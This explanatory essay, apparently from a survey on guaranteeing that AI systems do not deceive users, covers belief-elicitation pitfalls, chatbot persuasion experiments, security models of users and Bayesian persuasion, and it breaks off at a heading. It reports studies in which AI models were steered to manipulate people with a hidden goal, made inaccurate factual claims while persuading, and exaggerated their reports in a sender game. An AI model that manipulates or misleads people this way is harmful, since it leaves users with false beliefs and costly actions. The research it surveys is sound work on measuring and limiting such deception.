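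The researchers told participants the probability that the computer had picked the red urn, so participants knew what an honest report would be. When participants could see their chances of winning, 41.5% of reports were false, and the false ones tended to lie between the true number and 0.5. Some participants said they stayed near 0.5 because 0.5 gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked. When the researchers hid the chances and said only that honest reports were the most likely to win, 21.7% of reports were false, and the false ones no longer tended towards 0.5.

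So the incentive meant to produce honest answers made them worse. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed many such tests and concluded that the most popular methods all discourage truthful reporting in practice. Researchers should therefore tell participants that honest answers pay best, without explaining how the payment is calculated. Even then, about a fifth of the reports in the urn experiment were wrong, although participants only had to repeat a number they had been given.

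If people reported credences closer to 0.5 than the ones they hold, a system would look less deceptive than it is. For example, if a chatbot raises someone's credence in a falsehood from 0.5 to 0.95 and she reports 0.8, the measured change is 0.30 instead of 0.45.

Scoring rules don't solve Rosa's problem either. Tsakas shows that people with a stake in the outcome do best by misreporting, and Rosa, who thinks rain is 60% likely, would do best by reporting 30%. The rules also need an outcome that somebody can check, so they work for tomorrow's weather but not for whether the government should raise taxes. Researchers who study opinions like that usually just ask for a rating from 0 to 100, which makes even in-between believers like Ellen give a single number.

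### How the question affects the answer

Even when people answer honestly, their answers depend on what they were asked. In earlier experiments on whether AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated how much they believed an AI-written summary. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that this summary often included the evidence. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake because the flag moved might rate the summary lower after learning why the flag moved, but still think the landings were fake.

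Asking people about a belief can also change it. Setting out the evidence for a theory may make them temporarily surer of it. If so, their ratings would fall afterwards whatever the AI said. *Just the Facts* checks for these effects by changing the order of the steps, using less specific summaries, and having some participants chat with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of organised public deliberation. Half of its topics concerned how people and chatbots interact. Simply talking to a chatbot could plausibly change someone's views on those topics, so the study needed a control group.

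A control group that answers the same questions will show how much the questions alone change people's answers, but not whether the first question made people more wary of the chatbot. If Marta has just rated how safe a stain remover is on wool, she may read the chatbot's reply more critically than she would at home. Researchers can test for this by asking some participants only once, at the end.

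Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. This seems to matter less than one might fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, who told over 12,000 participants the hypothesis and found that this didn't change the results.

### How conversations with AI change beliefs

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the treatment group, the model tried to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

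Persuasion moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Effects seem to fade further over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters. The control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after a median of ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgement lasted for two weeks, but its follow-up included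 only 47 people.

A guarantee against deception can't rely much on a false belief fading with time, because people may act on it before it fades. Someone who buys a bad investment still owns it after she has forgotten the argument for it.

These experiments measure persuasion, whether honest or not. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the models' factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But people rated their political opinions, so the ratings don't show whether they believed the false claims or changed their minds because of the true ones. Telling one model to make up facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

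*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closer to measuring deception. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for it or against it. Those who heard the case for it then had a second conversation, in which another AI rebutted each false claim. Leaving people misinformed would have been hard to justify, but because of the correction, the researchers couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

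*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied manipulation, and measured what people did as well as what they said. In these Google DeepMind studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side. In some conversations the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, and in others they told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read flip cards that were also one-sided. Afterwards, participants could, for example, sign a petition or stake a bonus payment on their investment choice.

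Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the flip cards were unusually persuasive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its messages contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet there was often no significant difference in how many people changed their minds, and appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change. So counting manipulative messages, which doesn't require a model of the reader, is a poor way to measure their effect on beliefs.

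The researchers counted people as having switched sides only if their rating crossed 50, so this measure has the threshold problem from the previous section.

People's self-reports are also a poor guide to what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. In the DeepMind studies, Indian participants were more likely than others to commit to supplements and policy petitions, but less likely to have strengthened their beliefs. A guarantee based on ratings may therefore miss harm that shows up only in behaviour.

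### What averages hide

An average shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 9.4 points, or that one person in five moved by 47 points and nobody else moved at all. A limit on the average would not distinguish between these two cases.

AI responses can also move people in opposite directions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, and in 28.7% they became surer of a view that the AI shared. They became less sure without switching in 9.0%, and didn't change in 22.1%. In the remaining 19.3%, they moved away from the AI's position, sometimes giving up a view it had just confirmed. If the AI is right, these people end up further from the truth, and averaging everyone's belief changes cancels out some of the improvement among people the AI informed.

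We can't measure how many people a chatbot misled by counting those who changed their minds, because ratings also change for other reasons. As with the villagers who got the reassuring letter, we can use a control group to estimate the minimum number of people misled, but we can't identify them.

Researchers can look for groups who are easier to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI that was free to lie tried to talk people into particular answers, and the clearest sign that someone would be easy to persuade was that they didn't much enjoy thinking hard. Predicting how far a particular person's belief will shift is more difficult. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people, gave leading language models each person's initial belief rating and the full transcript of their conversation with an AI, and the models predicted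 the shift with only moderate accuracy.

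## Models of the user in security research

Predicting how far a message will shift someone's belief is hard, and security researchers mostly don't try. When a system they want to protect includes a person, they list a few things she can or will do and assume nothing about what she thinks, which is less than any other kind of human model assumes.

Many security proofs concern *protocols*, which are fixed exchanges of messages. In *X-Men*, Diego Sempreboni and Luca Viganò call the usual approach to these proofs "black&white". It assumes that attackers may do anything within their power and that everyone else, including the human users, follows the instructions exactly.

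In 2007, Carl Ellison proposed analysing *ceremonies*. His abstract, which appears in the blog post Shostack + Friends' *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), describes a ceremony as a protocol that also includes people. It covers communication between people and machines, such as what a screen displays, as well as what one person tells another and physical objects that carry data. The designer of a ceremony therefore has to analyse steps such as a user reading a code off her phone, which the designer of a protocol can leave out.

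### Comparing two codes

Suppose Lena wants to link her new laptop to her phone so that the two devices can exchange messages privately, and an attacker controls the network between them.

1. The laptop and the phone exchange keys and set up an encrypted connection.
2. Each device computes a six-digit code from its connection and displays it.
3. Lena compares the codes. She presses "Yes" on both devices if they match and "No" if they don't.
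4. The devices start exchanging messages once she has pressed "Yes".

If nobody interferes, the laptop and phone show the same code. If an attacker answers each device while posing as the other, each device is connected to the attacker instead, and the two screens show different codes, such as 482913 and 770264. Assuming the attacker can't influence the codes, the chance that they match is one in a million.

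If Lena is careful, she sees the mismatch and presses "No". If she skips the comparison and presses "Yes", the attacker can read everything. If she skips it with probability *s*, an attack succeeds with probability *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.000001. For *s* = 0.1 that is about 10%, and a twelve-digit code would leave it at about 10%, because a longer code shrinks only the second term.

The model represents Lena only by the number *s*. Researchers could estimate *s* by running the attack on volunteers and counting how many press "Yes". It doesn't matter whether she skipped the comparison because she was busy, trusted her laptop or thought the code was decoration.

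The designer could also have Lena type the code shown on the laptop into the phone, so that the phone does the comparing. But then the attacker can call her, claim to be from technical support and dictate the code that the phone expects. A model with one number doesn't cover this attack, so we need a more systematic way to describe what Lena might do.

### Adding mistakes to a proof

*Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) analyses human mistakes with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of protocols. An analyst gives Tamarin rules for what each participant and the attacker can do. Tamarin then searches for a sequence of steps that breaks the desired property, and returns either that attack or a proof that there is none.

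A human error, in their definition, is any departure from the steps the protocol assigns to the person, whatever her reasons. Their *untrained* user can do only three things: make up a piece of information, store one she receives, and send one she has to anybody. She may do these in any order, so she will do whatever the attacker asks. Basin and colleagues then add rules that she always keeps:

- Never tell anyone this kind of information (a private key, for example).
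- Tell it only to one particular recipient, over a channel nobody else can read (a password).
- Reject this kind of information, whoever sends it (a link to a software update).
- On receiving this kind of information, compare it with what you had at the start.

In one case, a user pays someone through a laptop that the attacker controls. She types the payment into the laptop, which passes it to her bank. The bank sends the encrypted details to a personal device, such as her phone, which displays them, and she presses OK. The property to prove is that the bank accepts a payment as hers only if she sent it.

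Tamarin proved this for a user who follows every step. For an untrained user, it found an attack in which the attacker submits his own payment and she presses OK without reading the screen. No combination of the four rules prevents this. Even the rule about comparing doesn't help, because it applies only to information she takes in. She already knows how to press OK, so she can do it without reading the screen.

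Basin and colleagues therefore changed the protocol. The phone displays a fresh code next to the payment details, and the user has to type it in to confirm. She can't get the code without reading the message, and once she reads it, the rule requires her to compare the details. An untrained user still copies the code without checking anything. Another protocol, Phoolproof, has the user enter the payment on the phone itself, which signs it before sending it.

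| How the user confirms a payment | Follows every step | Compares any details she reads | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses OK on the phone | Proof | Attack | Attack |
| Copies a code displayed with the details | Proof | Proof | Attack |
| Enters the payment on the phone | Proof | Proof | Proof |

The guarantee in the last row holds however badly the user behaves, but she can still be deceived. Suppose a swindler phones her, pretends to be her landlord and persuades her to enter his own account number. The bank receives exactly the payment she entered, so the property holds even though she has lost her money.

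One can also start with a user who makes no mistakes and add specific ones. Quamara and Viganò (2025), in *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, did this for a reception kiosk intended for Poste Italiane's headquarters in Rome. A visitor scans a code from her invitation, clicks a link that the kiosk emails to her, and receives a code that opens the turnstile. In their model, she can skip a step, add one, send the wrong thing, or act in the wrong order. A program produced a version of the procedure for each mistake, adjusted the kiosk's responses to match, and passed each version to Tamarin.

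Tamarin found failures even with no attacker in the model. For example, a visitor with two reservations who scans both codes could get two links and identify herself twice. But when a visitor used the code for a different booking throughout, Tamarin reported no failure, because every step was consistent with the others. The researchers recognized that the kiosk might admit her by mistake and suggested checking her appointment time. They left delays, such as clicking an expired link, for later work.

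Mistakes can also combine. *Honest Users Make Honest Mistakes* (Edstrøm, Gjøsteen and colleagues, 2025) uses Tamarin to evaluate combinations of user mistakes in electronic identity systems. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* arranges combinations of human threats in a lattice and checks the security properties at each point. These methods make the list of mistakes more thorough, but someone still has to write the list, and the methods don't measure how often people make each mistake. Quamara and Viganò collected no data from visitors, and they present this as an advantage because statistics about errors can't give definite guarantees.

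### What an unaided person can compute

A model of the user can also describe the limits of what people can do. In *Secure Human Identification Protocols* (2001), Hopper and Blum looked for a way for people to prove their identity to a computer while an eavesdropper watches, without using a phone, card or pencil. They call a protocol *(α, β, t)-human executable* if at least a fraction 1 − α of people can, with probability greater than 1 − β, carry out their part unaided and without errors within *t* seconds.

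In one version of the protocol, the user and the computer share a secret list of positions. The computer displays a row of random digits, and the user adds the digits in the secret positions and answers with the last digit of the total. If the positions are 2, 5 and 9 and the row is 4 7 1 0 8 3 3 9 6 2, she adds 7, 8 and 6 to get 21 and answers 1. An eavesdropper who saw enough correct answers could work out the positions by solving equations, so now and then she deliberately gives a random answer. The security proof for the basic form of the protocol, which uses only zeros and ones, assumes that recovering a secret from such partly wrong answers is too hard for any computer.

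Hopper and Blum tested the protocol on a Coke machine in their department's lounge, with rows of 200 digits and 15 secret positions. Anyone who identified themselves successfully got a free Coke. In a week, 54 people made 195 attempts and succeeded in 155 of them, taking 166 seconds on average. These results give rough values for β and *t*, but not for α, because the participants were volunteers from a computer science department. Hopper and Blum put their protocols at about (0.9, 0.2, 300), which means that one person in ten could manage them in five minutes. They hoped to reach (0.1, 0.1, 10) eventually. They acknowledged that nobody has a well-defined model of human computation, so such claims have to rest on intuition or trials.

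The same limit helps the attacker. If a person can remember little more than a running total while she works through the secret positions, an attacker can break protocols of this type by guessing only about half of the secret. *Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and Datta, 2013) later described a model in which the person also has a computer that she can trust to store information and calculate correctly.

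Limits like this could be useful in guarantees about AI systems. A reader checking each factual claim from the most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' study as it arrived would have about 25 seconds per claim. If a developer's guarantee relied on users checking the facts, it could be refuted by timing how long those checks take.

### Whether voters check their ballots

People often don't do things they are able to do, and researchers have measured this carefully for voting. With a *ballot-marking device*, a voter chooses candidates on a touch screen and the machine prints a paper ballot, which she feeds into a scanner. If malware changes what the machine prints, auditing the paper afterwards won't reveal it, because the paper itself is wrong. Security then depends on the voter following the last of Basin and colleagues' rules, to compare what she reads with what she had in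 mind.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants used real voting machines that the researchers had altered to change one race on every printed ballot. Of the 91 who voted without special instructions, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

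So the rule fails in two ways. Most people didn't look, and most of those who looked didn't notice the change. Basin and colleagues' rule-following user can't make the second mistake, because they assume she never applies a rule incorrectly.

A sign above the scanner telling people to check their ballots made no significant difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice the sign. Spoken reminders after the ballot had printed raised the reporting rate to 14%. The best result came from giving people a written list of candidates to vote for and then asking whether they had carefully reviewed each selection. In that group, 18 of 21 people reported the error.

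These rates determine whether anyone would discover an attack. Suppose a candidate is behind by 1% in an election with 1,000 voters at each polling place. Switching five votes per polling place would erase the lead. If voters catch and correct a fraction *d* of the altered ballots, the attacker must alter 5 / (1 − *d*) ballots at each one.

| Share of altered ballots that voters catch | Ballots the attacker must alter | Complaints per polling place |
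|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |

Bernhard and colleagues give the complaint figures for 20% and 80%. At the rate they measured when voters received no instructions, only about one in three polling places would get a complaint, and officials would probably attribute it to a confused voter.

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) conclude in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that most voters can verify their ballots but most don't. When Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required people to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from, they made four errors in 1,440 contests. In *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand*, Appel describes research by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in a real polling place, where half the voters didn't inspect their ballots and the others spent an average of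 3.9 seconds checking 18 contests.

The assumption that voters compare the ballot with their choices is therefore almost true when someone makes them do it and almost false otherwise. A guarantee that relies on users reading a warning or opening a cited source has the same problem. Testing such an assumption in a laboratory where participants must read everything would make it look far safer than it is.

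### Actions without beliefs

AI developers could benefit from stating these assumptions the way security researchers do. "She compares any payment details she reads" is short enough to print next to the guarantee, and the voting studies show how to test similar assumptions. Because they had stated the assumption, Basin and colleagues could also see what to change when it wasn't enough, as when they replaced the OK button with a code.

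But these assumptions are about people's actions, not the beliefs that matter for deception. In a survey after voting, 44 of Bernhard and colleagues' participants reported a discrepancy in their ballot, and five of them thought they might have made the mistake themselves. These five had noticed the change, which is all the security model requires. Yet if they went home blaming themselves, they had a false belief about the machine, and a guarantee against deception would have to count them as deceived.

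Definitions that treat belief as a way of acting, such as Ward and colleagues', have the same difficulty, because they depend on what the person would have done had she known the truth. Basin and colleagues' model lists what a user *may* do, as a proof covering all her possible mistakes requires. There, an untrained user may press OK whether or not she knows the payment is the attacker's, so the model doesn't determine whether she would have acted differently had she known.

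Tamarin can cover every mistake an untrained user could make because the user has only three kinds of action, which the analyst can list in full. A person reading a paragraph of advice may draw any number of conclusions from it, and nobody has a comparable list of those. An analyst can shorten the list by assuming rules, for example that readers take "no known side effects" to mean that someone has looked for them. But each such rule is a claim about how people interpret words, so adding it starts to turn a simple model of the user into a model of belief.

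Suppose a shopping assistant can't buy anything until its user has typed the price. A prover could show that it never spends an amount she didn't type, however careless she is. She types "£9", thinking she will pay it once, and the assistant signs her up to pay £9 every month.

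## Assuming an ideal Bayesian reader

Unlike security researchers, who assume almost nothing about what a user believes, economists who study communication usually assume a great deal. In their models, a *sender* has some information and chooses a message, and a *receiver* reads it and acts. The receiver knows how the sender chooses messages, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. These assumptions and her prior determine her credence after every message she could get, so economists have a complete human model. On this model, the shopper who typed "£9" would know how often the assistant's prices turn out to be monthly, and would allow for it.

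### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether anyone can persuade such a reader when she knows that he is trying to. In its main example, a prosecutor wants convictions whatever the truth, and a judge wants to give the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she is at least 50% sure of guilt. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what he decided, and the law requires him to report the full result.

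If he doesn't investigate, she acquits everyone. If he always finds out the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. But he can do better with an investigation that gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" result.
- Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 get a "guilty" result and 40 get an "innocent" result.

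Half of the 60 "guilty" results are correct, so the judge's credence after seeing one is 0.5, which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that 70 are innocent. The prosecutor can't get more convictions than this. If 40 innocent defendants got a "guilty" result, her credence would be 30/70, or about 0.43, and she would acquit everybody.

The judge's beliefs are right on average. She has a credence of 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40, which averages to 0.3, the true share of guilty defendants. The same would be true of any investigation, because Bayes' rule makes the average posterior equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the beliefs a sender can produce. This limit also explains the 60% ceiling, because if the judge reaches a credence of 0.5 in a share *c* of cases, 0.5*c* can't exceed 0.3.

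They also show that a sender gains at least as much in this setting as in any other kind of communication, so the ceiling applies to liars too. Suppose one supplement in five works, buyers know this, and they buy a supplement only if they are at least 50% sure that it works. No matter how a chatbot promotes supplements, ideal readers will buy at most 40% of them. If real customers buy 70%, they aren't reading the chatbot's messages as ideal readers would.

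In 30 cases, the prosecutor raised the judge's credence in an innocent person's guilt from 0.3 to 0.5. A rule that counts each movement away from the truth as deception would count all 30. But over all 100 cases, the average squared distance between her credence and the truth fell from 0.21 to 0.15, so her beliefs became more accurate. Her verdicts did not become more accurate, because she would have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone, and after the investigation she was still right 70 times, about the 30 guilty people she convicted and the 40 innocent people she acquitted. The prosecutor steered her without making her beliefs worse on average, and he got the whole benefit.

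The example relies on *commitment*, meaning that the prosecutor chooses the investigation before he knows the result and can't hide or change the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real cases that come close, such as clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. A chatbot usually writes its answer after seeing the relevant information, and its users can't check that it is following a published policy.

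### When talk is cheap

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents an older model without commitment, in which the sender already knows the truth and can send any message he likes. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they are free to send and nobody can check them.

Suppose a car dealer knows the quality of a used car, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to offer a price equal to the quality, and the dealer wants an offer 0.1 higher than that. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual offer and the offer they want.

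The dealer can't credibly tell her the exact quality. If she believed his figures, he would describe a car of quality 0.4 as 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would say 0.6. But he can credibly tell her whether the quality is below or above 0.3. She then offers 0.15 if it's below and 0.65 if it's above, the average qualities in the two ranges. When the quality is exactly 0.3, the dealer wants an offer of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which he gets. He prefers 0.15 for a worse car and 0.65 for a better one, so he has no reason to lie.

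This is an *equilibrium*, which means that neither the dealer nor the buyer can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and that the buyer's beliefs fit what the dealer does. A dealer with a bias of 0.1 can't credibly say anything more precise. In general, with a bias of *b*, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Here the two ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 long. With three ranges, the second and third would have to be 0.4 and 0.8 longer than the first. This is impossible because those differences alone add up to 1.2, and the three lengths must add up to 1.

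There is also always an equilibrium in which the dealer talks nonsense and the buyer ignores him. She then offers 0.5 for every car, and her average squared error is about 0.083. When he tells her which of the two ranges the car is in, the error falls to 0.031. The buyer learns less because of the conflict of interest, but she isn't fooled. If the car's quality is 0.95, her offer of 0.65 is too low, but she knows that cars above 0.3 vary a lot and that their average quality is 0.65.

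### Whether anyone can deceive an ideal reader

Deception almost disappears in this model, because the reader has already allowed for the sender's dishonesty. If every seller inflates claims by the same amount, buyers deflate them by that amount and end up with accurate beliefs. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes that such "puffery" is lying that deceives no one. If "deceiving" someone means giving her beliefs that don't follow rationally from what she knows, it can't happen in equilibrium. Eilat and Neeman (2023) suggest that deception can be judged only against what the receiver expects, since a sender can't deceive a receiver who doesn't believe the sender.

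This is a serious problem for a non-deception guarantee. Suppose a shopping assistant calls every product safe on wool. An ideal reader knows this, so she learns nothing from its answers and keeps her prior. A guarantee that ideal readers' beliefs will be right on average is therefore true of this assistant. It's also true of every other assistant anyone could build, because it follows from Bayes' rule and not from anything the assistant does. Katz and Lindell's students made a similar mistake when they wrote a definition of security that a useless encryption scheme could satisfy. (The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who knows exactly how the AI system she is rating behaves.)

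Sobel's own definition avoids this problem. He calls a message deceptive if another message the sender could have sent would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. Suppose the prosecutor knows who is guilty and writes the results himself, with the same frequencies as before. When he writes "guilty" about an innocent man, the judge's credence in guilt is 0.5, whereas it would have been 0 if he had written "innocent". So he has deceived her, even though 0.5 is the correct credence for someone who has seen that message. With this definition, deception can happen in equilibrium, but a sender can always avoid it.

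Some philosophers accept this strange consequence. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, discusses a predator that copies the flashes its prey use to find mates. Once the prey have adapted and a flash is equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, it no longer makes them think a mate is more likely. According to the post, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis agree that the predator's signal seems deceptive but keep a definition under which it isn't.

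Readers who expect exaggeration can also misunderstand an honest sender, just as a distrustful Trofim would misunderstand Pavel's true answer. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares penalties for untrue statements with penalties for misleading ones, using a model in which readers allow for exaggeration. In the model, the official language describes the truth imperfectly, as when a job applicant's grades don't reflect her ability. Heavier penalties for untruth reduce exaggeration, but they also make senders stick to the official measure where it is wrong, so readers learn less. With heavier penalties for misleading people, senders exaggerate more, but predictably, and readers learn more. This conclusion depends on readers knowing how much exaggeration to subtract.

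### A judge who ignores the base rate

Now suppose the judge forgets that 70% of defendants are innocent and considers only how much more often guilty people get a "guilty" result than innocent people do. Psychologists call this mistake *base-rate neglect*. With the prosecutor's original investigation, her credence after a "guilty" result is 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.7. She is 70% sure that each of 60 defendants is guilty, but only half of them are. Her average credence over all 100 cases is 0.42 instead of 0.3. The same messages that left the ideal judge right on average therefore mislead this one.

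A prosecutor who knows about her mistake can exploit it. Suppose his investigation clears only one innocent person in a hundred. After a "guilty" result, her credence is 1 / (1 + 0.99), or just over 0.5, so she convicts more than 99% of defendants on almost worthless evidence.

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, developed a general theory of persuading people who update wrongly. They found that for many common mistakes, the person's belief depends only on her prior and the belief an ideal reader would have reached. They call the rule that turns the ideal belief into the actual one a *distortion function*. A sender who knows this function can find his best strategy almost as easily as with an ideal reader.

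The judge who ignores the base rate has a credence of 0.7 when an ideal judge's would be 0.5, and 0.5 when an ideal judge's would be 0.3. She therefore convicts whenever an ideal judge would be at least 30% sure, which raises the maximum conviction rate from 0.3/0.5, or 60%, to 0.3/0.3, or 100%. A cautious judge who moves only half as far from her prior as she should convicts only when an ideal judge would be at least 70% sure, so the maximum is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants when the prosecutor chooses the investigation that wins the most convictions from each judge.

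| Judge | Ideal credence at which she convicts | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Moves half as far as she should | 0.7 | 43 | 13 | 87 |
| Ignores the base rate | 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The cautious judge does better than the ideal one, because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find something similar for shoppers: a customer who is biased against a product when she processes information about it can end up better off on average than an unbiased one. They also prove that no mistake of this type helps the sender in every situation or hurts the sender in every situation, compared with facing ideal readers. A developer who has proved something about ideal readers therefore can't assume that real readers will fare only slightly worse, or worse at all.

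When readers make mistakes, the order and timing of messages also matter. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) extends De Clippel and Zhang's theory to a sender who reveals information in two steps. This doesn't help him with an ideal reader, because a single message could achieve the same result, but it can make a difference with a reader who makes mistakes. For example, someone who forgot her earlier beliefs whenever she received a new message would be swayed mostly by the last one. This matters for chatbots, which can choose what to mention first over a long conversation.

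### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested how far real receivers are from ideal ones. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at UCLA play a game much like the car dealer's. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who sent a message about it to the receiver. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned more points the closer this choice was to the true number, and the sender earned more the closer it was to the true number plus a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. The players knew the bias, and no two of them played each other more than once.

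When the bias was 4, the theory predicted that messages would be worthless and that receivers would always choose 5. Across the 580 observations at this bias, the correlation between the messages and the receivers' choices was 0.54 instead of 0, so receivers put a lot of weight on messages from people with a strong reason to mislead them. They earned 65.8 points on average, but would have earned 71.6 if they had ignored the messages and always chosen 5.

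But receivers were right not to ignore the messages completely, because senders revealed more than the theory predicted. When the message was "5", the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, and the average was 3.25. Based on the frequencies that Cai and Wang report, a receiver who took "5" literally would have earned about 70 points, and one who chose 3 would have earned about 80. So receivers discounted the messages too little. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned to do better over a session of 31 rounds.

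Other experiments suggest that this depends partly on the game. *Cheap Talk Games* reports that players in Taiwan also revealed more than the theory predicts, but came closer to the prediction with three possible states than with five. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that senders still exaggerated and gave away too much even when they wrote their own messages, and that free text benefited senders more than receivers.

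People also misread silence. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, and each can display its grade or hide it, but can't fake it. Restaurants with a 5 will display it. Diners should then realise that a restaurant with no sign has a 4 at best, so those with a 4 will display theirs too, and so on down. An ideal diner who sees no sign concludes the grade is 1. But if diners assume a missing sign means an average grade of 3, restaurants with a 1 or 2 will hide their grades and gain from it.

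*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and they were right on average about how receivers would react. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk in the same experiment. Each sender publicly chose a plan for what to say in each of two possible states. After learning the state, the sender could privately change the plan. The message then came from the original plan with a probability that the researchers set, and otherwise from the revised one. When this probability was 1, the sender had full commitment, like the prosecutor. When it was 0, the original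 plan did not bind the sender. Senders could lie in some versions of the game and could only withhold the truth in others.

Players followed the main predictions. Receivers paid more attention to the original plan when it was more likely to count. As commitment increased, senders conveyed more information when they could lie and less when they could only withhold the truth. With full commitment, the theory predicts that receivers will learn the same amount under both rules, but they learned more when senders couldn't lie. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to senders who behaved as though they had no commitment, and found that receivers' mistakes in updating couldn't explain it. So the model can be wrong about the sender as well as the reader.

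### Language models as senders

Developers also can't assume that AI senders will behave as the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as the sender in a version of the car dealer's game. Each model was given a number between 0 and 1 and the rule for its score. The score was highest if the receiver's choice exceeded the number by a set bias of up to 0.12.

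In theory, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can convey only which of two ranges the number is in. Instead, the models generally stated the number plus their bias, so that 0.50 became 0.62. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the models' messages scored about 0.82 at this bias, compared with 0.18 in the best equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

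Whether these messages are deceptive depends on who reads them. The receiver in the study was a program that had learned from the recorded messages how they related to the true numbers. It could subtract the 0.12, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. A person who gets one message has no such records. If she takes 0.62 at face value, she is wrong by 0.12, and she will be wrong in the same direction every time.

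A bad model of the reader can also distort results a lot. In one condition, the researchers told the models how many ranges the best equilibrium has. When the bias was 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated a correct range in most of its messages. The original program misread this format, treating "Interval 7" as the number 7, and gave the messages a score of 0.17. A corrected program gave the same messages 0.54, close to the 0.53 that the theory predicts.

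The experiment doesn't show what models would do when vagueness benefits them, because it didn't benefit them against a program that had already learned their habits. There is some evidence that larger models are better strategists. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models' choices about what to disclose were closer to the predictions of Bayesian persuasion. It also cautions that language models in the role of receiver don't update exactly as ideal readers would, so a developer can't get an ideal reader just by having a model play one.

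### What the ideal reader is good for

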